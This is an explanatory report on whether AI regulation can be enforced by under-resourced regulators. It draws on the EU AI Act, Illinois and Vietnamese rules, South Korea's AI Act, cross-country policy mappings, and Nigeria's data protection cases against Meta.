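# Can AI rules be enforced where regulators are weak?

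## What enforcement requires, and what three AI rules ask of a regulator

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation sets legal duties for the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. The European Union, several US states, Vietnam and other jurisdictions have passed such laws since 2024. Some duties concern everyday uses, such as the duty to label artificial video. Others concern general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. A handful of companies, almost all in the United States and China, train the most capable of these models. These frontier developers have customers in countries that have no such company and no agency experienced in supervising one.

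A law of this kind changes what companies do only if somebody enforces it or companies expect somebody to. Enforcement capacity is a regulator's ability to detect a breach, prove it, impose a sanction and ensure that it takes effect. In a thin-capacity state, regulators lack the staff, money, skills or independence to do this reliably.

Private lawsuits can do some of a regulator's enforcement work. Polinsky and Shavell explain in "Law, Public Enforcement of" (2008) that victims who know who harmed them have a motive to sue, but the state may need its own investigators where victims cannot tell who caused the harm or where the culprit is hard to find. Victims of AI systems often cannot tell who harmed them. For example, a job applicant screened out by a model may never learn that a model read the application.

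### The enforcement chain

In an invented case, a law requires chatbot companies to report serious failures to a national AI office, and a foreign company with many local users doesn't report one. The office needs a register or a notification to know that the law covers the company. It has to learn of the failure from users, journalists or a disgruntled employee. As proof, it needs logs and internal records, which may be on servers in another country. To impose a fine, it needs a legal basis and an official with the power to sign the decision. The company can appeal, and judges will look for procedural mistakes. If the decision survives, the office still has to collect the money or compel the company to change its product. That requires the company to have a local presence, meaning assets, staff, a licence or infrastructure in the country through which the authorities can reach it.

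One broken link is enough to make the rest of the work useless, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *d* be the chance that the regulator detects and proves the breach, *u* the chance that the sanction then survives appeal, *s* the share of the fine that the regulator collects, *F* the fine, and *C* the cost of complying, which is what the company saves by breaking the rule. A company that looks only at the money complies when

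*d* × *u* × *s* × *F* > *C*

Polinsky and Shavell use a single probability, which this condition splits into parts. They credit Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, with the underlying idea of discounting a fine by the probability of having to pay it, and the economist Gary Becker with reviving it in a 1968 article.

The fine set in law can be a poor guide to whether companies will comply, as two hypothetical countries show. In both, complying costs a company $800,000. Country A sets a fine of $50 million, but its regulator catches one breach in ten, wins 40 percent of appeals and collects a quarter of what the courts uphold. The expected fine is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25 × $50 million, or $500,000, so the company ignores the rule. Country B sets a fine of $2 million, but its regulator catches 60 percent of breaches, wins 90 percent of appeals and collects 95 percent of the money. The expected fine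 is about $1.03 million, so the company complies. Country A could also make compliance cheaper than the expected fine by raising its fine above $80 million or by catching two breaches in ten.

Becker's argument, as Polinsky and Shavell restate it, is that a state can save money by raising the fine and employing fewer inspectors, without weakening deterrence, because inspectors cost money and a fine is only a transfer. This will appeal to a government short of inspectors, but it works only if the state can collect the fine, and the state can't collect more than the offender's wealth. For a foreign company the limit is probably much lower, at whatever it keeps within reach of the local courts plus whatever it would lose by leaving the market. A larger fine also gives the company more reason to fight the case, which lowers *u*.

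Wrong decisions also weaken deterrence. Suppose a regulator clears a share *a* of the guilty companies it investigates and punishes a share *c* of the innocent ones. The gap between the expected fines for breaking and keeping the rule is then multiplied by 1 − *a* − *c*. If *a* is 20 percent and *c* is 10 percent, deterrence falls by 30 percent. An agency without technical staff is likely to make more of both kinds of mistake.

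### Four limits on regulators in developing countries

Economists have long asked why regulation that works in rich countries disappoints in poor ones. The standard survey, *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries* (Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2009), builds on the late work of the French economist Jean-Jacques Laffont. A version of it opens Wren-Lewis's Oxford thesis, *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries* (2010). Estache and Wren-Lewis study electricity, water and telephone companies and find four limits: capacity, accountability, commitment and fiscal efficiency.

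Limited capacity is the most familiar weakness. Regulators are short of money, sometimes because the government lacks funds and sometimes because it wants to undermine the agency. Civil-service pay scales make it hard to hire specialists. In a 2002 survey by the African Forum for Utility Regulation, cited by Wren-Lewis, a third of the agencies had to pay government-set salaries and two-thirds needed government approval for their budgets. Outside the agency, weak auditing systems and inexperienced judges add to the problem.

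An agency with good staff may still serve someone other than the public, which is the problem of accountability. In Laffont's model, the regulator sometimes learns a company's true costs. It can hide that finding but can't fabricate one, and the company will pay it to stay silent, up to what the secret is worth to the company. Outsiders can't distinguish a regulator that hid a finding from one that searched and found nothing.

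Commitment concerns whether contracts and rules continue to bind both the government and the company over time. Laffont, with J. Luis Guasch and Stéphane Straub, studied infrastructure concessions in Latin America between 1985 and 2000 and found that the parties had renegotiated more than 40 percent of those outside telecoms. Governments asked for most of these renegotiations and companies for about a third. Two African telecom cases are closer to the problem with AI rules. In Ghana, the fixed-line monopoly entered the mobile business despite an explicit ban. In Tanzania, the regulator tried to enforce regional mobile licences, but the dominant operator disagreed and began to expand nationally.

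Limited fiscal efficiency means that a state can raise tax money only at a high cost to the economy. Laffont put the extra cost of raising one dollar at well above a dollar in many developing countries, compared with about 30 cents in developed ones. Taxes pay for inspectors, laboratories and courts, so this limit makes the other three limits harder to fix.

Remedies for different weaknesses can also conflict. A country short of experts does well to pool them in one agency that covers several sectors. If corruption is the greater worry, several agencies with overlapping information may be safer, since a regulator gains little by hiding what another will reveal. Wren-Lewis concludes that there is no universal best practice for developing countries. Auriol, Estache and Wren-Lewis (2017) show in *Can supranational infrastructure regulation compensate for national institutional weaknesses?* that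 handing regulation to a regional body may reduce or worsen the problems that weak national institutions cause.

Unlike a water company, which has pipes in the ground, a model developer may have nothing in the country except users. The Ghanaian and Tanzanian regulators therefore had an easier task than AI regulators would, because the operators they oversaw had masts and offices there.

### Copying the form of a regulator

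In 2000 Mali privatised its water and electricity company on the advice of international consultants. It adopted a framework that had succeeded in developed countries, with an independent regulator and prices that covered costs. Much of the population could not afford those prices, so the government had to pay subsidies. Politicians were soon in constant negotiation with the company, and the regulator became less independent. The foreign operator left the country soon after an attempted renegotiation in 2005.

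Mali's reformers apparently meant the regulator to work, but reformers are sometimes satisfied with copying an institution's form. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010), in *Capability Traps?*, call this "isomorphic mimicry", a term they draw from the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell. It means adopting forms that work elsewhere to camouflage a lack of function. *Looking like a state*, by the same three researchers, describes it as substituting "looks like" for "does". The practice persists because donors and international agencies often reward an organisation for adopting best practice on paper, whether or not it then performs. An AI office with a statute and a director, but nobody who can read a model evaluation, would fit the description.

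Pritchett and colleagues also describe a related failure, "premature load bearing", in which a young organisation receives tasks that are too complex too soon, fails at them in public, and ends up weaker than before. Some of Wren-Lewis's data are consistent with this. In a panel of 153 electricity distributors in 18 Latin American countries, creating an independent regulator appeared to raise the firms' efficiency where the regulator was well governed and to lower it where governance was poor.

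Pritchett and colleagues don't object to copying a vaccine or a method of desalinating water, but they worry about copying work that requires discretion and many interactions between people. By that standard, a country can probably copy another's incident form with little risk, but a copied audit regime needs people who can judge an audit.

### Three AI rules

A compute threshold applies to an AI model once the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), passes a set limit. The best-known example is in the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings it under the Act's stricter duties for models with systemic risk. The developer counts the operations, and *Article 52* requires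 it to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers it has had since 2 August 2026: requests for information and for access to a model, orders to reduce risks, fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and withdrawal or recall.

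An audit mandate is a legal duty to have a system or firm checked against a stated standard, either internally or by an outside auditor. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to retain an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, while the state receives a redacted report. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, only the state's Attorney General can enforce the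 Act. Penalties are up to $1 million at first, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold, and up to $3 million after that.

An incident reporting duty requires a firm to tell a named authority about a defined kind of harm or failure within a set time. Vietnam, which has no frontier developer, has such a duty in the AI law that took effect on 1 March 2026. *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation on the government's news portal, VGP, defines a serious incident as an event in the operation of an AI system that causes, or threatens to cause, significant harm to life, property, cybersecurity, public order or several other interests. Developers and providers must promptly repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority at the same time. Organisations and people who use the system must also record and report the incident.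 The authority verifies the report and can order a suspension or recall. The law says "promptly" and leaves the details to government regulations, whereas Illinois gives its developers 72 hours.

Each rule makes its own demands on the agency in charge:

| Rule | Data | Expertise | Access | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Training compute of each large model, including models that nobody notified | Staff who can check a compute estimate and test a model | Training records and, for tests, the model itself | A fine or a market ban that reaches a developer abroad |
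| Audit mandate | A list of the firms under the duty, and their audit reports | Staff who can tell a thorough audit from a thin one | The full report and the auditor's working papers | Penalties for the developer and some hold over the auditor |
| Incident reporting duty | Reports from firms, plus complaints and press reports to catch what firms leave out | Staff who can sort reports and trace a cause | Logs and technical records of the system | Penalties for silence, and the power to suspend a system |

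Under all three rules, the first evidence of a violation comes from the company itself: its compute count, the report of an auditor it chose, or its account of a failure. This saves the state a great deal of work, but *d*, the chance of detection, stays low unless the agency can check the company's evidence against another source.

The rules differ in when they apply. Polinsky and Shavell compare a fine for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with a fine for the spill when the tank bursts. The fine for the tank can be smaller and deter equally well, because most substandard tanks never burst. A smaller fine helps where the offender has few assets to seize. Compute thresholds and audit mandates resemble the rule about the tank. Incident reporting usually starts with an event like the spill, which is easier to notice, but by then the harm has often happened.

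Laws vary most in how much access they give regulators. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. Digital Watch reported in *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* that an early draft of the detailed procedure also mentioned model weights, which are the trained parameters, and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Vietnam's law requires providers of high-risk systems to explain to the authorities how a system works in functional terms, but does not require them to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or parameters. Vietnamese investigators may therefore have to rely on the company's description to establish the cause of a failure.

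### Weak at what?

"Weak" describes an agency faced with a particular task, not a nation. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, holds some of the widest powers over frontier AI that any government has claimed. Yet shortly before those powers took effect, Christoph called it significantly underresourced for its mandate in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The unit for the riskiest models was small, and qualified outside evaluators were even scarcer. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Many member states were also late. Deasey-Weinstein notes in a 2026 opinion piece, *When the framework doesn't fit*, that only 8 of the 27 had designated their single points of contact for the Act.

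Deasey-Weinstein leads AI work for the digital strategy of the Cayman Islands, which have 89,000 people and no AI regulator. The islands have a financial regulator that is used to risk-based rules and an ombudsman's office that handles cross-border compliance, and the plan is to equip both for AI. It isn't yet clear whether this will work. A financial regulator that already supervises banks has much of what it needs to enforce rules on a bank's use of an AI model, but not on the company that trained the model.

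*Global AI Governance* makes the same division worldwide. Most countries have firms that deploy models but none that develop them. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer expect these countries to succeed in regulating local deployers, which are subject to domestic sanctions and benefit when their competitors obey the law too. They expect much more trouble with foreign developers, which know far more than the regulator and compete with it for the same scarce experts. Their prediction about deployers depends on there being many competing firms, and they base it on market structure, without enforcement records to test it against.

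## AI duties in force in countries without a frontier developer

A first test of the forecast by Hacker and colleagues about local deployers and foreign developers is to see whom countries without a frontier developer have tried to bind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) records the duties that concern general-purpose AI in the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions. Nineteen have no frontier developer, among them France, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Peru, and the twentieth is the European Union. Many of them are rich and well administered, so limited regulatory capacity can't explain all the findings.

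### How the researchers counted

Five researchers worked from official texts, not news reports or summaries, between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They counted a text if it defined general-purpose AI or a sub-class such as generative AI, or if it contained duties that respond to risks specific to such models. They left out defence and national security, court judgments and most voluntary promises by companies. They divided each text into provisions, normally one per section, and sorted these into four areas: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who bears the duty, how firmly it is worded, and whether the provision is law in force.

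The researchers counted an empty area as a confirmed absence only if they had searched every type of source for that country and an outside expert had reviewed the result. The data contain 382 provisions from 101 texts, and 205 confirmed absences. Most trackers of AI policy list only the provisions that exist, so their users can't tell a country with no reporting duty from a country that nobody checked.

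The totals are a rough measure, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge. A long guideline yields more provisions than a short statute with one demanding duty. They also chose the twenty jurisdictions rather than drawing them at random, and warn against generalising from them.

### Few binding duties, and fewer on developers

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. The researchers count ten of the twenty jurisdictions as having none, but binding rules do apply in all or part of three of them. France and Germany have written none of their own because the EU's AI Act applies there directly. The United Arab Emirates seems to count among the ten because its only binding provisions come from the data protection regulations of a free zone, the Dubai International Financial Centre. The other seven,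 Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland, have no binding text on general-purpose AI.

Much of the binding law outside the EU does not apply to the companies that train models. Brazil's binding provisions are in criminal, judicial and electoral rules. One Brazilian resolution governs the courts' own use of AI, and another applies to anyone who distributes synthetic campaign material. All twelve British provisions come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of them imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. An Australian online safety standard binds suppliers of internet services. In each case the authorities extended a regime that already had people or organisations to regulate. This pattern fits the forecast by Hacker and colleagues, but it shows only where lawmakers thought they could enforce rules, not whether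 anyone complies.

Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted more ambitious general AI laws with mandatory duties for developers, but none has passed. Brazil's bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. One of them said that academics, companies and civil society all opposed the government's text at the hearings. Chile's administration, which took office in March 2026, has not backed the bill.

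Even a binding prohibition can be enforced only if somebody notices a breach. Of the 127 prohibitions in the data, 56 percent name no means of detection. Among the rest, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 percent name an outside monitor, such as the police in Taiwan or a returning officer in Singapore. Absolute bans lack a detection mechanism more often than conditional ones, with 27 of the 39 naming none. They tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints and ordinary policing.

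South Africa is the only jurisdiction with nothing in any of the four areas. It withdrew its Draft National AI Policy in April 2026, before adoption; Schwab and colleagues do not give the reason. Adopting the policy would probably not have created a binding duty, since such policies set a direction for later laws. General statutes, such as those on data protection, may still apply to AI companies there, but the count leaves them out unless their text singles out harms specific to general-purpose AI.

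### Evaluators without powers

To act against a company over a dangerous model, a state must be able to test the model and issue an order. Schwab and colleagues found that the same institution can seldom do both. They list 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI. About 48 percent have enforcement powers, but nearly all of those are ministries and regulators that predate AI rules. Governments created 31 of the 144 specifically for AI, and only four of the 31 have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the Emirates, and a Kenyan AI commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill. The researchers classify nine of the 144 as dedicated AI regulators, but five of those nine have no enforcement powers, including the British, Canadian and Indian safety institutes.

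The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for the strength of their safeguards. However, it has no statutory mandate, and it tests the models that companies choose to submit. If it finds something alarming, it can publish the finding but can't order the company to change the model.

Some separation between testing and enforcement is normal. A police laboratory does not prosecute, and companies may show more to a tester that can't fine them. But the institutes' findings have almost no legal connection to the agencies that could act on them. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its own results. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments could close this gap by changing mandates, without waiting for an international agreement.

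That advice comes too early for the countries with the least capacity. None of the eleven evaluation bodies is in Africa or Latin America, so a government there would first have to set up or borrow an evaluator. The researchers recorded each body's formal powers but did not check whether it has the staff or budget to use them.

### South Korea's AI Act

Apart from the EU, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample that has legislated binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Vietnam also has an AI law in force but is outside the sample. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes the Korean Act in detail. Park is a law professor in Seoul who has campaigned to amend the Act, so his judgments are those of a critic, but his description follows the text closely.

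The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which also regulates telecoms, enforces it. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and must label its output. Providers of "high-impact" AI must have a risk management plan, human oversight and records of their safety measures. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Act by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the areas of use that can make AI high-impact, including drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loans.

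Article 32 goes further and covers developers of the largest systems. If a system's training compute passes a set limit, the company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the minister. The duty to submit results is unusual, since fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected require anyone to share the outcome with a named authority.

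Under a presidential decree, the safety duties in Article 32 apply only to a system that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP (ten times the EU's figure), uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls outside Article 32 in Korea. When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had reached the compute threshold and estimates suggested that only a few American models had, so the strictest part of the Act applied only to foreign companies.

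The Act partly solves the problem of reaching them. A foreign company must appoint a representative in Korea if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total annual turnover of at least 1 trillion won;
- AI-related turnover of at least 10 billion won;
- an average of at least one million Korean users in the last quarter of the preceding year;
- an earlier fine under the Act.

Korea's sanctions are much weaker than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003 percent of turnover, while the EU's 3 percent ceiling would be 30 billion won. Even if the ministry detected every breach and collected every fine, the expected fine would be less than a safety engineer's annual salary. The ministry can also order a company to correct a breach or suspend a service. A suspension would harm a company with a million Korean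 users far more than the fine would.

The ministry has set a one-year grace period for investigations and fines, during which it investigates only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. If the year began when the Act took effect, it ends in January 2027. Since the ministry would normally investigate before ordering a suspension, the grace period probably delays most suspension orders too.

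A shortage of inspectors does not explain Korea's restraint. The ministry described the Act as "minimum necessary regulation" that focuses on promoting industry. Park says the government also listened carefully to American technology companies because it valued the US alliance, wanted to avoid trade disputes and needed access to the companies' technology. Expertise was short earlier, in parliament, where only three of the twenty members of the responsible committee had a background in science or technology. Park blames uneven expertise for flaws such as two overlapping duties to label synthetic content. But Korea has written its detailed rules, and its decree is the only regulation among the 101 texts in the mapping that was made under a general AI statute.

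Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves about the Korean Act. In their abstract they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but in the body of the paper they cite Article 30 of the Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. The available evidence favours the abstract. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) gives Article 30 a heading that begins "Support for verification and certification", while the headings of Articles 31 and 32 begin with "Obligation". According to the legal commentary in Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, Article 30 calls on companies that offer high-impact AI to "endeavor" to obtain verification and certification in advance. It would be hard to prove that a company had not tried. Article 32 comes closer to an evaluation duty, because a developer can hardly assess the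 risks of a frontier model without testing it, but the article prescribes no test.

### Binding rules across 135 countries

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers far more countries in less legal detail. Its data run from November 2023 to September 2025 and concern AI policy in general, including labour, public services and the environment. Of the 135 countries, 126 show some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score is about 35 out of 100, and only 28 countries have set up independent oversight bodies.

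The gap between richer and poorer countries is widest for binding rules. Where a country had an active framework for a policy area, the framework was binding in 58 percent of cases in the Global North and 22 percent in the Global South. The EU's AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the Index's first edition. Adams and colleagues found signs that governments were carrying out their frameworks in 55 percent of cases worldwide and 45 percent in the Global South.

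Results from the Index and the mapping are not interchangeable. For example, Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, praises Peru in a foreword to the Index for one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. Schwab and colleagues list only prohibitions in a criminal statute for Peru, probably because the country's main law concerns AI in general and so falls outside their count.

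Dhar also disputes the usual explanation for the gap. He thinks countries in the Global South have the legal skill to write binding rules but lack bargaining power, because they depend on foreign models, infrastructure and capital. In another foreword, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme lists bargaining power alongside financing, technical evaluation capacity and institutional bandwidth. South Korea's example gives Dhar's view some support, because the country is rich and has a capable ministry but still chose tiny fines, partly out of regard for the United States. The low rate of implementation fits Opp's list better, because a government that has already adopted a framework still needs money and staff to carry it out.

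### Guidance that companies obey

Whether an AI rule is legally binding doesn't always show how much pressure companies are under to follow it. Korea's Act is binding, but its ministry has put most penalties on hold. None of Japan's 25 provisions in the mapping is in binding law, yet a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Part of the pressure comes from government purchasing. Under a June 2026 guideline, companies can sell generative AI to the Japanese government only if they complete check sheets and have their systems verified before release and again after major updates.

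The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued a guidance note on AI in February 2026. The note is formally soft law, but an expert reviewer said that it works as hard law because a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but an expert whom the researchers interviewed said that chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI.

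These three accounts rely on what a few experts said, and nobody has measured compliance. It is still plausible that banks take their supervisor's AI guidance seriously, even without an AI statute or a new agency. A bank that loses its licence could lose its whole business, which is a far larger penalty than most fines, and its supervisor already receives its reports and knows its managers. The same guidance could have no effect if it came from a weak agency with no licence to withdraw or contract to award.

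The Emirati central bank also asks banks to have outside specialists review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year, which puts some pressure on developers through their contracts with banks. But only a few companies sell frontier models, and a bank that wants one may have to accept the seller's terms. If the developer refuses the review, the central bank can only forbid the bank to use the model.

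## Data protection in Nigeria: two fines against Meta

Nigeria has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, but its consumer and data protection laws apply to foreign technology companies. Two agencies have used those laws against Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) fined Meta $220 million in 2024, and the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) ordered it to pay $32.8 million in 2025. An AI regulator would also face rich foreign companies with tens of millions of local users and servers abroad.

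### The competition agency's case

On 4 January 2021 WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy and told users to accept it by 8 February if they wanted to keep using the app. The FCCPC began a preliminary investigation that May, according to *Nigerian Meta decision*, an analysis by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. The FCCPC (2025) itself gives 2020 as the starting year but also says the investigation lasted 38 months. May 2021 fits better, because it is 38 months before the July 2024 fine.

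The suspected breach was easy to find because WhatsApp had sent its new terms to every user. The FCCPC took until January 2024 to prove it. This required technical skill, some of which the National Information Technology Development Agency provided. In April 2024 Meta offered a package of remedies, which the FCCPC rejected as inadequate.

The final order combined competition, consumer and data protection law. The FCCPC treated the misuse of personal data as an abuse of Meta's dominant position, so one agency could pursue the whole matter. ARTICLE 19 points out that in the EU, several authorities had examined Meta's conduct with little coordination. Meta also had to build a screen where users could agree or refuse to share additional data, and both the FCCPC and the NDPC had to approve the design first. More than 50 million Nigerians used WhatsApp, according to DW's *Nigeria fines Meta $220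 million over data violations* (2024), so the fine came to less than $4.40 a user.

Meta appealed to the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal and lost on nearly every point on 25 April 2025. The tribunal held that the FCCPC had given Meta a fair hearing and had the power to act on data protection, but it set aside one order for lack of a sufficient legal basis. Legit.ng reported in *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal* that Meta had 60 days to pay and had to return to its 2016 data-sharing terms. The tribunal also told Meta to cooperate with an independent compliance audit, according to the Nigerian lawyers Hilary-Nwokonko and Izuogu (2025) in *Merger Control 2025*.

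WhatsApp said it would seek a stay and appeal again, Nairametrics reported. The payment deadline passed in June 2025. Two months later, the FCCPC told Techpoint Africa that it had no update, and Meta did not reply (*Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine*, 2025). In September 2026, Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reported that the company was negotiating an out-of-court deal with the FCCPC after losing its first appeal. Neither side has confirmed a payment, and Meta would have little reason to negotiate over a fine it had already paid in full. It is unclear whether a further appeal is pending.

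The FCCPC detected a breach, proved it and defended its sanction before a tribunal, but more than two years after the order it had apparently still not collected the money. Delay benefits the company even if it eventually pays. At an interest rate of 10 percent, paying a $220 million fine two years late is equivalent to paying about $182 million on time, unless the debt itself carries interest.

### The data protection commission's case

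The second case began in 2023, when a Nigerian NGO, the Personal Data Protection Awareness Initiative, petitioned the NDPC about Meta's use of data on an estimated 61 million Facebook and Instagram users, according to Lawyard's *Data Privacy Lawyers Move to Halt Meta–NDPC Consent Judgment*. The NDPC opened an investigation that September. After 17 months of letters and meetings with Meta, it issued its "Final Orders" on 18 February 2025. It found that Meta had not obtained specific consent for behavioural advertising, which selects adverts using a profile of each user's activity. The NDPC imposed eight corrective orders and a "remedial fee" of $32.8 million, about 54 cents for each of the estimated 61 million users.

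Meta went to the Federal High Court in Abuja eight days later. On 4 March Justice James Omotosho allowed it to seek judicial review but refused to suspend the orders in the meantime, TheNigeriaLawyer reported. Meta argued that the NDPC had denied it a fair hearing. The NDPC replied that the suit broke procedural rules and that the court had no jurisdiction.

The judge was due to rule on 3 October 2025, but he held the ruling back after lawyers for both sides told him that day that they were close to a settlement, according to Channels TV (2025). The two sides signed the settlement on 30 October, and on 3 November the court adopted its terms as a consent judgment, which gives an agreement the force of a court order without deciding who was right. No court tested the NDPC's findings, and nobody outside the court knows how the judge would have ruled. Enforcement ended at an earlier stage than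 in the FCCPC's case, and the NDPC agreed to end it.

### From eight orders to "best endeavours"

The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies of the settlement and the judgment and compared them with the Final Orders in April 2026, in *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), which allAfrica also carries. Little of the original decision survived:

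| Final Orders, February 2025 | Settlement, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Obtain express, specific consent for behavioural advertising | "Best endeavours" to improve safeguards, taking into account the legal duty to have an appropriate basis for processing |
| Assess how Meta's data processing affects human rights and democratic development | The same general promise, with a reference to the law's requirements for impact assessments |
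| Stop sending data abroad without the NDPC's approval | The same general promise, with a reference to "safeguards" for transfers |
| Explain the risks of profiling in the privacy policy | No specific term |
| Stop collecting data about non-users from users | No specific term |
| Add a link to videos about dangerous data practices, and create educational programmes with approved institutions | No term |
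| Give Nigerian users and businesses opportunities similar to those in Europe and the United States | No term |
| Pay $32.8 million | No fee; Meta pays the lawyers whom the NDPC hired for the case |

A promise of best endeavours is a promise to try, which is as hard to enforce as the South Korean duty to "endeavor" to obtain certification. The duties mentioned in the settlement also add little to existing law. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that the Nigeria Data Protection Act already requires lawful processing, impact assessments and safeguards for transfers.

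Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the NDPC released it from all claims about the dispute. The NDPC can still act under the statute, but it cannot enforce the old orders or start new proceedings over the same matters. If Meta continues a practice that the NDPC condemned in 2025, the company could argue that the release covers that practice, and a court would have to decide.

The Data Privacy Lawyers Association of Nigeria sued Meta and the NDPC on 16 December 2025 to overturn the consent judgment. According to DNL Legal and Style's *DPLAN Sues Meta, NDPC Over $32.8m Consent Judgment*, the association argues that a statutory fine is public revenue, which the NDPC has no power to give away. It also alleges collusion to avoid a ruling that might have upheld the sanctions. In a separate commentary, its lead counsel, Olumide Babalola, called the clause that sets aside the Final Orders arguably the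 most concerning part of the agreement.

### What Meta paid

The NDPC denies that it waived the whole fine. Its spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, told BusinessDay that Meta had paid part of the money to the government and that joint initiatives had replaced the rest. He did not disclose the amount.

The published documents support only the second half of that account. The terms that Premium Times describes include no reduced fine, and the only payment is to the NDPC's lawyers. They do mention "specific remedial considerations" from Meta in support of Nigerians' data rights, which could include joint projects. In June 2026 the NDPC launched a two-year programme of training, research and public awareness, and described it as one of Meta's commitments under the settlement, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). It gave no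 budget. Meta may have paid the government under some other arrangement, but the only evidence is the spokesperson's statement. A headline on the trade site PPC Land said Meta settled the case for $32.8 million, which is inconsistent with the terms.

The first joint project required little of Meta. In February 2026, the company announced a six-week campaign on Facebook and Instagram to encourage Nigerians to use privacy tools it already offered, such as login alerts (Meta, 2026). The Final Orders had called for videos about the dangers of manipulative and unlawful data processing, a less comfortable subject for Meta.

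### The threat to leave

While both cases were open, Meta told a Nigerian court that it "may be forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in the country. BBC's *Meta threatens to cut off Facebook in Nigeria over huge fines* and other reports linked the threat to fines from three agencies totalling more than $290 million. But Meta did not mention WhatsApp, the service at the centre of the $220 million case. According to Techpoint Africa, the court papers objected to the NDPC's demand for approval before any data left the country, which Meta called impractical. The dispute also covered the NDPC's order for a link to educational videos.

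These orders may well have worried Meta more than the money did. A company pays a fine once, but a requirement that an official approve every data transfer could disrupt the service for as long as it is in force. Other governments could also copy it.

Meta's threat to leave put pressure on the government because tens of millions of Nigerians use Facebook every day. If Meta had left, it would have lost its Nigerian revenue, but the government would have faced the anger of those users and would have had little chance of collecting the fine. If officials estimated that a shutdown would do $2 billion in damage and had only a 5 percent chance of happening, the expected damage would be $100 million, about three times the NDPC's fee. They would then have a reason to give way even if they thought Meta was almost certainly bluffing. The public's dependence on Facebook also makes it harder for a regulator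 to use its strongest penalty, an order to suspend the service, because a suspension would hurt users in the same way as the company's departure.

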